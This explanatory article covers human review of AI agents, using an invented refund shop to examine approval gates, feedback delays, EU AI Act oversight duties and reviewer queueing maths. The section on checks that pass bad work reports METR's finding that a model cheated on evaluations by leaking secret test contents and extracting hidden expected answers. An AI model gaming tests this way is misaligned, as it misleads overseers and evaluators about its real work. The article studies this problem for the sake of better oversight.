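# Human review of AI agents' decisions: doing it in time and using it to improve the agent

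## How a review loop for an AI agent works

In human review of an AI agent, people check the agent's actions before or after they take effect, and their judgements then change how the agent behaves. Review matters more for agents than for chatbots because a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it, while an agent may already have sent a payment or deleted a file by mistake. Agents also work quickly and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade through a workflow (Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*). Most of the difficulty in running a review comes from people being much slower than the agents they check.

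### Agents and runs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools through which it can act, such as by running code or calling other software. A language model becomes an agent mostly by working in a loop. It reads the task, picks a tool, receives the result, and picks again until it has an answer. *Agents with tools*, a documentation page for Apache Airflow, an open-source system that schedules and runs data jobs, includes a log of such a loop. The agent lists the tables in a database, fetches the layout of one, runs a query and then answers. This took three tool calls and four requests to the model, which chose the order of the steps.

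A run, also called a transcript or a trace, is the full record of one task: the agent's inputs, steps, tool calls and result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world once the agent has finished. A flight-booking agent may end its run with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. So a reviewer (the person who judges an agent's action, plan or result) needs more than the agent's closing message.

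### A shop that refunds customers

The example here is an invented online shop whose agent decides refund requests. For each request, the agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order and reads the refund policy. It then pays or refuses the refund, and writes to the customer. The shop's numbers are also made up, to keep the arithmetic easy.

The agent makes 2,000 decisions in a ten-hour day, or 200 an hour. It escalates 20% of them, meaning it sends them to a person instead of letting them go ahead. At this escalation rate, the shop's five reviewers receive 40 cases an hour. Each reviewer needs six minutes a case, so together they can clear 50 an hour. Before any review, 8% of the agent's decisions are wrong, or 160 a day. Some grant refunds that the policy forbids, and some deny refunds to customers who were entitled to them.

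Checking everything would take 200 hours of reviewing a day, or twenty people with no breaks. The shop has five.

### Before the action or after it

An approval gate stops the agent until a reviewer or an automated check allows the action. After-the-fact review means judging an action or a run after it has taken effect. With a gate, the shop pays a refund only after a reviewer agrees. With after-the-fact review, the customer gets the refund within seconds, a reviewer checks it that evening, and the shop tries to recover the money if the agent was wrong.

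A gate can prevent harm, but it delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones. If the shop picked its 40 hourly cases at random, about 37 customers an hour would be held up over a decision that was already correct. After-the-fact review delays nobody, but it can only repair harm. The choice between them depends largely on the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still prevent or undo it at acceptable cost. The shop can cancel a store credit the next morning, but it will struggle to recover a transfer to an account that the customer has since emptied.

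Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). But Anthropic's own model classified the calls, each in isolation, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to undo. The figure is therefore not a reliable guide for a company whose agents move money.

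Most real arrangements are mixtures. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, describes one in which the agent runs freely and stops only for particular signals, such as an irreversible operation, sensitive data or low confidence. The refund shop works like this. No one reviews its other 1,600 daily decisions before they take effect. Unless someone reads a sample of them afterwards, the shop will learn of mistakes only from customers who complain, and those who got money they weren't owed will not complain.

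Gates are common in practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask people for approval while the agent is running. But users often turn these requests off. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but manual approval is the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may be people changing a setting to suit themselves. Watching also suits a programmer with one agent on the screen, but a reviewer can't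 keep up with 200 refund decisions an hour that way.

### Reviewing an action, a plan or a result

A gate can hold back a single action, a whole plan, or a finished piece of work. Most of the production systems that Wang and colleagues examined hold single commands or calls for approval. This gives the finest control but causes the most interruptions. The researchers report that one request to restructure a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, and that a reviewer's attention declines as prompts pile up (approval fatigue). The prompts also tend to show little, often just the raw command on one line.

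In plan review, the agent drafts its steps and a person accepts or edits them before any work starts. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a review screen for programming agents that lets users rework a long plan before the most resource-intensive part of the job begins. The reviewer makes one decision instead of many, but a step in an approved plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out.

Reviewing the finished result lets the reviewer see everything, and it suits work that has no effect until somebody accepts it, such as code. Devin, a commercial programming agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the completed code change.

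For a refund request, the shop should require review just before the agent sends the payment or the letter of refusal, since that action commits the shop. The reviewer should see what the agent has done so far as evidence. Reviewing the result would be too late because the money would already have moved, and reviewing a plan wouldn't help much because the steps hardly vary from one request to the next.

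### One request, all the way round

A complete review loop has eight stages: select, wait, judge, record, combine, change, test and release. Suppose a customer wants $240 back for a coat that arrived 41 days ago. The shop allows returns for 30 days, or 90 if the goods are faulty. The customer mentions halfway through a long message that the zip has come apart, but the agent treats the request as an ordinary late return and prepares a refusal.

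The shop selects the case for review because its rule sends any request above $200 to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a common order for such rules, in which the system first blocks the actions it never allows, then lets through those it always allows, and sends the rest to a person.

The agent then stops and the case waits in a queue. In what *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) calls a review episode, the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Agno, which sells software for building agents, says the person who asks for an action, such as a $10,000 refund, should not be the one who approves it.

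A reviewer opens the coat case, reads the customer's message against the policy, and sees that the customer reported a faulty zip. She rejects the agent's refusal and writes that the 90-day rule for faulty goods applies. A verdict that also states what the agent should have done is called a correction. The system records the correction with the run, and the customer gets the $240, which settles the case for the customer.

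The verdict has not yet changed the agent. It might reflect an unusual case, so somebody has to combine it with others and look for a pattern. This is hard when the verdicts contain little detail. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports on an internal question-answering bot at the chip maker NVIDIA, whose team reviewed 495 thumbs-down ratings. They traced 26 to questions that the bot had sent to the wrong specialist component and, by extrapolation, about 16 to bad rewording of the question. They classed the remaining 453, or 91.5%, as "other". A thumbs-down shows that somebody was unhappy but not what to fix, which the reviewer's sentence about the 90-day rule does explain.

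Suppose the shop's team finds that the agent overlooks faults in late returns about ten times a day. They can change the agent by rewording its instructions, adding a rule that corrects its output, or retraining the model. They then have to test the change, because a clumsy fix for faulty coats could make the agent refund every late return.

*AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework that automates part of the review loop. An expert describes the error in ordinary language, and a language model drafts a rule to correct it. Code then checks that the rule is well formed and catches the case the expert complained about, and identifies which other cases in a sample it would change. If the rule catches cases it shouldn't, the model narrows it and the checks run again, up to three times. No rule takes effect until the expert approves it. The design is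 sensible, but the paper gives no measurements showing that it makes an agent more accurate.

The last step is to release the new version. The next customer with a broken zip on day 41 should then get a refund without human review.

### Two delays

This loop has two delays. Decision delay is the time from the agent's request for review to the reviewer's verdict. Learning delay is the time from a verdict to a change in how the deployed agent behaves.

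Decision delay harms the case under review. The customer has to wait, and the agent can't finish the request until the verdict arrives. If the reversibility window closes before then, the verdict comes too late to help that customer.

Learning delay harms later customers because the agent keeps making a mistake that someone has already caught. At ten overlooked faults a day, a fix that takes 20 working days lets the agent repeat the error 200 times, compared with 30 times for a fix that takes three days. Reviewers will catch some of these repeats, spending six minutes on each. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but may not shorten the learning delay, so the agent could repeat a mistake for months even if every verdict arrived within four minutes.

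A long learning delay is usually due to the number of people involved. In the ordinary process, as Omran and colleagues describe it, an expert explains the problem informally to an engineer, who interprets the explanation, changes the agent's code or instructions and redeploys the agent. The expert then checks whether the engineer understood. Teams can shorten the delay, as in the customer-support system described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025). Staff recorded their judgements during live conversations and a pipeline added these to the training data, which cut the model's update cycle from months to weeks.

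However, reducing either delay takes time from the same reviewers. If each of the shop's five reviewers spent an extra minute per case writing down a reason, a case would take seven minutes and together they could clear about 43 an hour, only slightly more than the 40 that arrive. *Agent-in-the-Loop* recommends that support staff note missing knowledge immediately when response-time commitments permit, and leave judgements such as which of two answers was better until later.

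### What an implemented loop looks like

Apache Airflow, the job scheduler mentioned above, has a documented review feature that covers the middle of the loop. The feature is part of an add-on package for AI tasks. Apache Airflow (2026) released the package's first version on 13 April 2026. Its two forms of human oversight are a single approval gate on a model's output and a back-and-forth between reviewer and agent.

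Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes how the reviewer and the agent interact. After the agent produces its first output, a reviewer opens a chat page and approves it, rejects it or requests changes. If the reviewer approves the output, it goes to the next task, and if the reviewer rejects it, the task fails. If the reviewer requests changes, the agent receives the reviewer's comments and produces a new version for the reviewer to judge.

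Two limits keep the loop from running forever. By default, the reviewer sees at most five outputs. She can ask for changes to the first four but must approve or reject the fifth. If she asks for changes again, the task fails without another call to the model. The team can also set a timeout for all the rounds combined, including the time the agent spends rewriting, and the task fails when it runs out. The agent's output is therefore never approved just because the reviewer didn't respond, which protects the shop's money but leaves a customer with a valid claim waiting.

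Waiting also tied up computing capacity in older versions, because the task kept running and checked for an answer every ten seconds by default. Version 1.2.0 of the package suspends the task between rounds when it runs on Airflow 3.3 or later, so a review that lasts hours doesn't occupy a worker. Apache Airflow's *apache-airflow-providers-common-ai Changelog* (2026) dates that version to 23 November 2026.

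This gate can come too late for a refund agent. The reviewer judges the finished output, after the agent has used its tools, so if one of those tools pays customers, the payment has gone out before the reviewer can reject the output. A retry might pay the customer twice, because the agent starts again and repeats its tool calls unless the team has switched on a setting that replays completed steps from a journal. The shop could let the agent only recommend a refund and have a later task make the payment. Or it could use a separate feature, added to Apache Airflow in version 1.0.0 on 19 October 2026, that lets a person approve the agent's tool calls before they run.

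The agent uses the reviewer's comments to write the next version of the same output. Airflow stores the comments along with every output the agent produced, but somebody at the shop still has to read them, notice the broken zips, and change the agent.

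## Why some agent decisions need a person's judgement

The refund shop's reviewers spend 40 hours a day on the 400 decisions that the agent escalates. That time is well spent only if a person contributes something that the agent and automatic checks can't. There are five plausible reasons to think a person does. Three concern getting the decision right: the agent's instructions have gaps, automatic checks can pass bad work, and the outcome may come too late to learn from. The other two, accountability and the law, would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake.

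### Gaps in the instructions

The shop's policy gives customers 90 days to return faulty goods but never defines "faulty". A broken zip is plainly a fault, but it's unclear whether a lining that has worn through after five weeks of hard use is one, and whoever wrote the policy never considered that case. The agent will decide anyway, and it will probably treat the next worn lining in much the same way, so its decision becomes the shop's practice without anyone at the shop having chosen it.

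Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that gaps like this are unavoidable because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions, or every failure, in advance. They conclude that somebody has to judge the agent's actions while it works. The premise seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Once a reviewer has decided that a worn lining counts as a fault, the shop can add this to the agent's instructions and nobody needs to decide it again, so a gap justifies asking a person once, and again when a new kind of case turns up.

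Gaps seem to be common. Anthropic looked at why its programming agent, Claude Code, stops work on its own. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When users interrupted the agent, they did so 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections. Anthropic's own model sorted the reasons, from samples of 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions. The agent also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

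An agent may not find the gaps and ask about them on its own. The refund agent, for example, never asked about the coat with the broken zip. Anthropic recommends training models to find such gaps and ask about them, but it also warns that its own agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

Some agent decisions have no single right answer. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Because the reviewers were simulated, this figure doesn't measure how much real people disagree, but the example illustrates why they might. Two engineers can agree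 on exactly what a command will do and still disagree about running it unattended because one is willing to accept more risk, so the choice belongs to whoever bears that risk.

### Checks that pass bad work

An automatic check is also a set of instructions somebody wrote, and it has gaps too. Suppose the shop scores its agent by the share of customers who don't write again within a week. The agent could score well by refunding everybody, or by refusing refunds so firmly that people give up.

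The clearest recent measurement of this problem is the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks by METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests what AI models can do. METR usually reports a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the agent runs.

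GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

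METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust.

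The same runs therefore produced estimates that differed by a factor of more than twenty, depending on what METR counted as doing the task. The automatic score couldn't settle that question, because runs that cheated also got good scores. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating may not be the same in other work. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

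An agent can also pass a check without cheating and still produce work that people would reject. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects, in which automatic tests check whether the agent's code works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the test results with the decisions of people who maintain the projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The sample was modest, with four maintainers from three projects reviewing 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance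 to revise their work after criticism.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests sometimes reject valid solutions because they were written to confirm one particular change.

A person has to compare the shop's check with what the shop actually wants, because the agent's score doesn't show whether the two match. That person doesn't have to look at everything. The shop could have someone read 20 runs a week that passed the check, and rewrite the check if the reviewer disagreed with it. That is far less work than approving each refund.

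### Outcomes that come late or never

The shop can't tell from a year of records how many refusals were mistakes, because some wrongly refused customers will simply shop elsewhere. To find out, it needs someone who knows the policy to read the cases.

Research is an extreme example of work with no quick outcome, because it can take years to learn whether an idea was any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper worthy of a top conference, with six days, $3,000 of credit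 for using the model, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the software they ran on. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

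The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, got poor results, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

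Criticism didn't help much either. The agents repeatedly had other AI systems review their drafts, and the reviews identified many of the faults that the authors later found. But they listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited it in their final reports.

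The study had only five runs (two pilots, two main runs, and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol that had similar results). Its graders were also co-authors of the study, had answered the same questions themselves by other methods, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Even with these limits, the scores were far below acceptance, and the agents' final self-reviews fell short of it too. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments, so the cheating that METR saw doesn't always occur. They plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which may do better.

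When nobody knows the outcome, a human reviewer's judgement may also be unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The original authors' verdicts were valuable because the authors had spent months on exactly those questions. A refund reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, and knows the policy no better than the agent does, has no comparable advantage.

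### Someone to answer for the decision

A customer who has lost $240 may want to know who made the decision, and "the agent" isn't a satisfying answer because nobody can discipline an agent or take it to court. Some decisions also require authority that the agent doesn't have. Because the budget is hers, a manager can give a loyal customer a refund that the policy doesn't allow, even if she knows nothing about the case that the agent doesn't.

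Mitchell and her co-authors trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields, two of which help distinguish the jobs that person can have. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise a consequential act. An employer can judge someone hired to catch errors by measuring how well she catches them, but accuracy is only part of what matters when someone's job is to authorise an act.

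But accountability doesn't require a person to approve each case. The manager can authorise a rule, such as "pay valid claims under $200 without asking", and answer for its results, much as she would for a junior employee's work. Approving cases one by one may even weaken accountability. If a reviewer has to clear ten cases an hour from one-line summaries, she becomes responsible for decisions she has barely considered. Mitchell and colleagues complain that companies leave oversight almost entirely to users but give them almost none of the means to do it. An approval step therefore supports accountability only if the approver has enough time and information to judge the case, and the authority to reject it.

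### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These are either stand-alone systems in listed fields or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the listed fields.

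The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to fit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
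- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action in advance. The article requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), where at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before the organisation acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. However, the power to reverse an output is of little use once the agent has sent money that nobody can recover, so an approval gate may be the only practical way to comply for irreversible actions.

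These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market when its date arrives falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

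The refund agent doesn't obviously belong to any of these fields, but a similar agent that screened the shop's job applicants probably would.

### When a person adds nothing

Turan accepts that the case for human judgement has a limit. Where there is an objectively right answer, such as whether a bank transaction was fraudulent, he would measure the person and the machine against it and use whichever predicts better. He argues this without testing it, but it is hard to disagree with.

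Suppose the shop sometimes pays a refund before the goods come back, if the agent expects the customer to return them. Within two weeks, the warehouse scanner shows whether the parcel arrived. The shop could give 1,000 of these cases to its reviewers as well, without showing them the agent's predictions. If the agent got 30 wrong and the reviewers 50, letting the reviewers overrule it would make the decisions slower and probably worse. (The shop should also weigh the errors, since losing a coat may cost more than annoying a customer.)

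This works because the shop finds out whether the parcel arrived, whichever prediction it acted on, and because the agent has no access to the scanner. The same comparison would fail for faulty coats, because the shop wouldn't find out that it had wrongly refused a customer. It would also fail if the agent could influence the measurement, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's tests. But many tasks do have a fixed measure, and agents already do better than people on some of them. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at narrow, checkable research tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. The agents that failed in the researchers' own study faced a different kind of problem.

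Anthropic objects to laws or company rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. It says such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It bases this argument on how people use agents. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but in only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic's classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

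This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody compared the harm done with and without approval, and better models could explain both the higher success rate and the fewer interventions. Anthropic also sells the agents that such a rule would slow down. It concedes that software is unusually easy to test, so supervision from a distance may suit other fields less well. But the claim is modest, and reviewers who face a long stream of prompts let dangerous commands through. A blanket rule would also make reviewers give a database lookup as much attention as a payment.

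### A test for one type of decision

Asking about one narrow type of decision at a time works best, because a broad category such as "refunds" covers cases that need quite different treatment. The order of the questions also matters.

1. Does the law require a person to confirm this decision, or does it commit something that only a particular person may commit? If so, that person decides, however accurate the agent is.
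2. Will the true outcome become clear within weeks, whichever way the decision goes, from a source that the agent can't influence? If so, measure the agent and the reviewers against it and use the better one.
3. If not, could somebody write a rule that two experienced reviewers would apply in the same way? If so, write it, let the agent apply it, and have a person read a sample of the results.
4. If no such rule is possible, does the reviewer know something relevant that the agent doesn't, or can she find it out? If so, send her the decision. If not, a gate only makes the customer wait, and the shop should first get the reviewer better information.

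When a customer returns a coat late and reports a fault, no law requires a person to decide the claim, and the manager has let the agent settle it. But if the agent refuses a valid claim, the shop may never find out. A written rule is enough for broken zips but not for worn linings, where a reviewer can ask for a photograph and compare it with other coats of the same model. The shop should send claims about worn linings to the reviewer if the money at stake justifies six minutes of her time.

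## Keeping the wait for a reviewer short enough

The shop's five reviewers can clear 50 cases an hour and only 40 arrive, yet more than half of the cases have to wait because they arrive irregularly. Six may come within a minute, and a reviewer who was idle for the previous ten minutes can't use that time to review them. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts the average wait from a few numbers. It also shows how a small rise in the escalation rate can raise the wait from three minutes to nearly an hour.

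### Calculating the wait

The arrival rate, *λ* (lambda), is the number of cases that join the queue each hour, which is 40 at the shop. The service rate, *μ* (mu), is the number that one reviewer can clear in an hour, which is 10 because a case takes six minutes. A team of *c* reviewers can clear *cμ* cases an hour, or 50 with five reviewers. Utilisation, *ρ* (rho), is the share of this capacity that the arrivals take up:

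*ρ* = *λ* / (*cμ*) = 40 / 50 = 80%

The average reviewer is therefore busy for 48 minutes of every hour.

Little's law connects the length of a queue with the time spent in it. If *L* is the average number of cases waiting and *W* is the average wait, then:

*L* = *λW*

This holds for any queue that isn't growing indefinitely, even if cases arrive irregularly, so the shop can use it to check its records. If 40 cases arrive an hour and 20 are waiting on average, the mean wait must be half an hour.

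Little's law can't predict the wait before the shop has a queue to count. For that, the shop needs the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. It gives *C*, the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. Let *a* = *λ*/*μ*, the amount of work arriving, measured in reviewers. Here *a* is 4, meaning that the arrivals would keep four people fully occupied. Then:

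*C* = *B* / (*A* + *B*)

*A* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)!

*B* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × 1/(1 − *ρ*)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. *A* adds up the relative likelihoods of all the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and *B* does the same for the situations in which nobody is. For the shop, *A* is 34.3 and *B* is 42.7, which makes *C* about 0.55. To get the mean wait, divide by the team's spare capacity:

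*W* = *C* / (*cμ* − *λ*) = 0.55 / (50 − 40) = 0.055 hours, or 3.3 minutes

The agent makes 200 decisions an hour, so each extra percentage point on the escalation rate adds two cases an hour.

| Escalation rate | Cases an hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Cases waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 80% | 55% | 3.3 minutes | 2 |
| 23% | 46 | 92% | 81% | 12 minutes | 9 |
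| 24.5% | 49 | 98% | 95% | 57 minutes | 47 |
| 25% or more | 50 or more | 100% or more | – | grows without end | grows without end |

Going from 40 arrivals an hour to 49 less than doubles the chance that a case has to wait, but it cuts the reviewers' spare capacity from ten cases an hour to one, and the wait is inversely proportional to spare capacity. At 50 an hour, the reviewers could keep up only if they were never idle. Random gaps between arrivals sometimes leave them idle, and they have no spare capacity to catch up afterward.

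The escalation rate could rise from 20% to 24.5% without anyone at the shop deciding to raise it. A new product that causes more disputes could raise it, and so could more cautious wording in the agent's instructions.

The figures are long-run averages, and a queue near full utilisation takes a long time to reach them. At 49 cases an hour it would take weeks, so if the shop started each morning with an empty queue, its average wait would stay well below 57 minutes. A shop that carried its backlog over to the next day would eventually average 57 minutes.

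### Breaks, nights, bursts and specialists

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any reviewer can take any case, and that reviewers never take a break. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. With a mean of six minutes, about 5% would take more than 18 minutes. The exponential assumption may be too pessimistic. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean wait would be roughly half as long.

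The other assumptions mostly make the result too optimistic. When one reviewer goes to lunch, the remaining four can clear 40 cases an hour, exactly as many as arrive, so the shop has no spare capacity until she returns. Slower reviews also reduce spare capacity. The extra minute per case for writing down a reason, for example, would raise the mean wait from 3.3 minutes to about 18.

A burst of cases leaves a backlog that lasts longer than the burst. Suppose a courier loses a van full of parcels and 70 cases arrive in one hour. The reviewers can clear 50 an hour, so 20 are left over. The usual 40 cases an hour then keep coming, which leaves time for only ten of the leftover cases each hour, so the backlog takes another two hours to clear.

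Waits are longer for cases escalated at night. If the agent kept working for the 14 hours when the reviewers were at home, and escalated only five cases an hour, the reviewers would find 70 cases waiting in the morning. Clearing them alongside the day's new cases would take seven hours, and the first customer of the night would already have waited 14 hours. If the agent escalated ten an hour overnight, the shop would receive 540 cases a day and could clear only 500, so the backlog would grow every day even though the daytime figures looked fine.

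Sending cases to specialists splits the shared queue and lengthens the wait. If each of the five reviewers handled only one kind of product and received eight cases an hour, utilisation would still be 80%, but the mean wait would rise from 3.3 minutes to 24, because cases about shoes would pile up while the coat specialist sat idle. The shop can avoid most of this delay by training every reviewer to handle the common cases and keeping specialists for the few that need them.

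### Comparing the wait with the reversibility window

How long a wait is too long depends on what can go wrong in the meantime. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building rules into the software that runs an agent, requires every rule that sends an action to a person to specify a reversibility window. Besanson calls having a person in the loop "a measurable property of the queueing system" and calculates the expected wait with the Erlang C formula. If the expected wait is longer than the window, he considers the review ineffective, even if the queue is stable and somebody eventually looks at every case.

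His worked example is a purchasing agent. Any order of €50,000 or more stops and goes to the purchasing managers, who have 600 seconds to respond. If a manager approves the order, the agent places it. If she rejects it, the agent makes a new plan. If she changes it, the system checks her version against its fixed rules before it goes out. If nobody responds in time, the system refuses the order and ends the run.

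The test is a good idea, because many companies could claim to have human oversight without knowing how long their reviewers take. But it is too lenient, since it uses only the average time in the queue. If the refund shop adopted the same ten-minute limit, it would pass easily with its mean wait of 3.3 minutes. Even its mean decision delay, which includes the review, is within the limit at 9.3 minutes. Yet 36% of verdicts would arrive too late. (When the work arriving would occupy exactly one reviewer fewer than the shop has, the share of verdicts that take longer than a time *t* is e^(−*μt*) × (1 + *Cμt*).) Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve this, because 19% of the reviews would take more than ten minutes on their own. The shop would do better to set a target for the share of verdicts that arrive in time, and to measure that share from its records.

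The meaning of the window is also unclear once a gate has stopped the action. Nobody needs to reverse an order that hasn't gone out, so the 600 seconds aren't a physical limit. Besanson treats them as a setting that the company chooses with its lawyers and the manager responsible. The relevant limit for an action behind a gate is how long it can wait before the delay itself does harm, while for a payment the agent has already made, it is how long the shop can still cancel it. These limits can be very different for the same refund.

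Besanson evaluated SARC on simulated purchasing tasks, so the paper has no measurements of how long real reviewers take. Its argument for the test depends on the arithmetic, which is standard.

### When no verdict comes in time

Besanson's rule is to refuse any action that no reviewer has judged within the window. He argues that if the system approved actions whenever nobody responded, review would disappear as soon as the queue became overloaded. His argument is convincing for a large purchase order, which a buyer can usually submit again the next day.

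Refusing also keeps the queue short, which can hide a shortage of reviewers. If 60 cases an hour arrived at the shop and five reviewers cleared 50, a queue that held every case would grow by ten an hour. With automatic refusal, the queue would stay stable, but at least one case in six would be refused without anybody looking at it. Over a day, that is 100 customers, many of whom would write in again and add to the next day's arrivals. A shop that refuses on timeout therefore has to count its timeouts to detect the shortage.

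Refusing an action does harm when someone needed the agent to act. Suppose an agent at a bank asks to freeze an account that a thief is emptying. If the system refuses because no reviewer is free, the thief keeps taking money. "Refuse" can also be ambiguous, because the agent's action may itself be a refusal. If the system had blocked the agent's letter refusing the customer's claim about the coat with the broken zip, the customer would have had no money and no answer. So the shop has to choose a default for each type of action by working out what happens to the customer if the agent does nothing.

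Holding the case is better when the delay does little harm and the customer knows about it. The shop could reply that a person is looking at her claim and will answer by tomorrow. Holding the case keeps the money safe and doesn't wrong anyone permanently, but it works only if the reviewers have enough spare time to catch up.

A third option is for the agent to act immediately in a way that the shop can undo. The agent could issue a store credit at once, and a reviewer could check it before the next morning. The review still takes six minutes, but it can be done later. Suppose 49 cases an hour arrive and nine of them can safely wait until no other cases are waiting. The other 40 would then wait about six minutes on average instead of 57, and the nine would wait about five hours. The customer might spend the credit before it is reviewed, so the shop should limit these credits to amounts it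 can afford to lose.

These defaults deal with cases that are already late. To prevent delays, the shop has to add reviewers or escalate fewer cases. At 49 cases an hour, a sixth reviewer would cut the mean wait from 57 minutes to three. That is a large return on one salary, but the new reviewer has to know the refund policy, and the shop can't hire someone during a burst.

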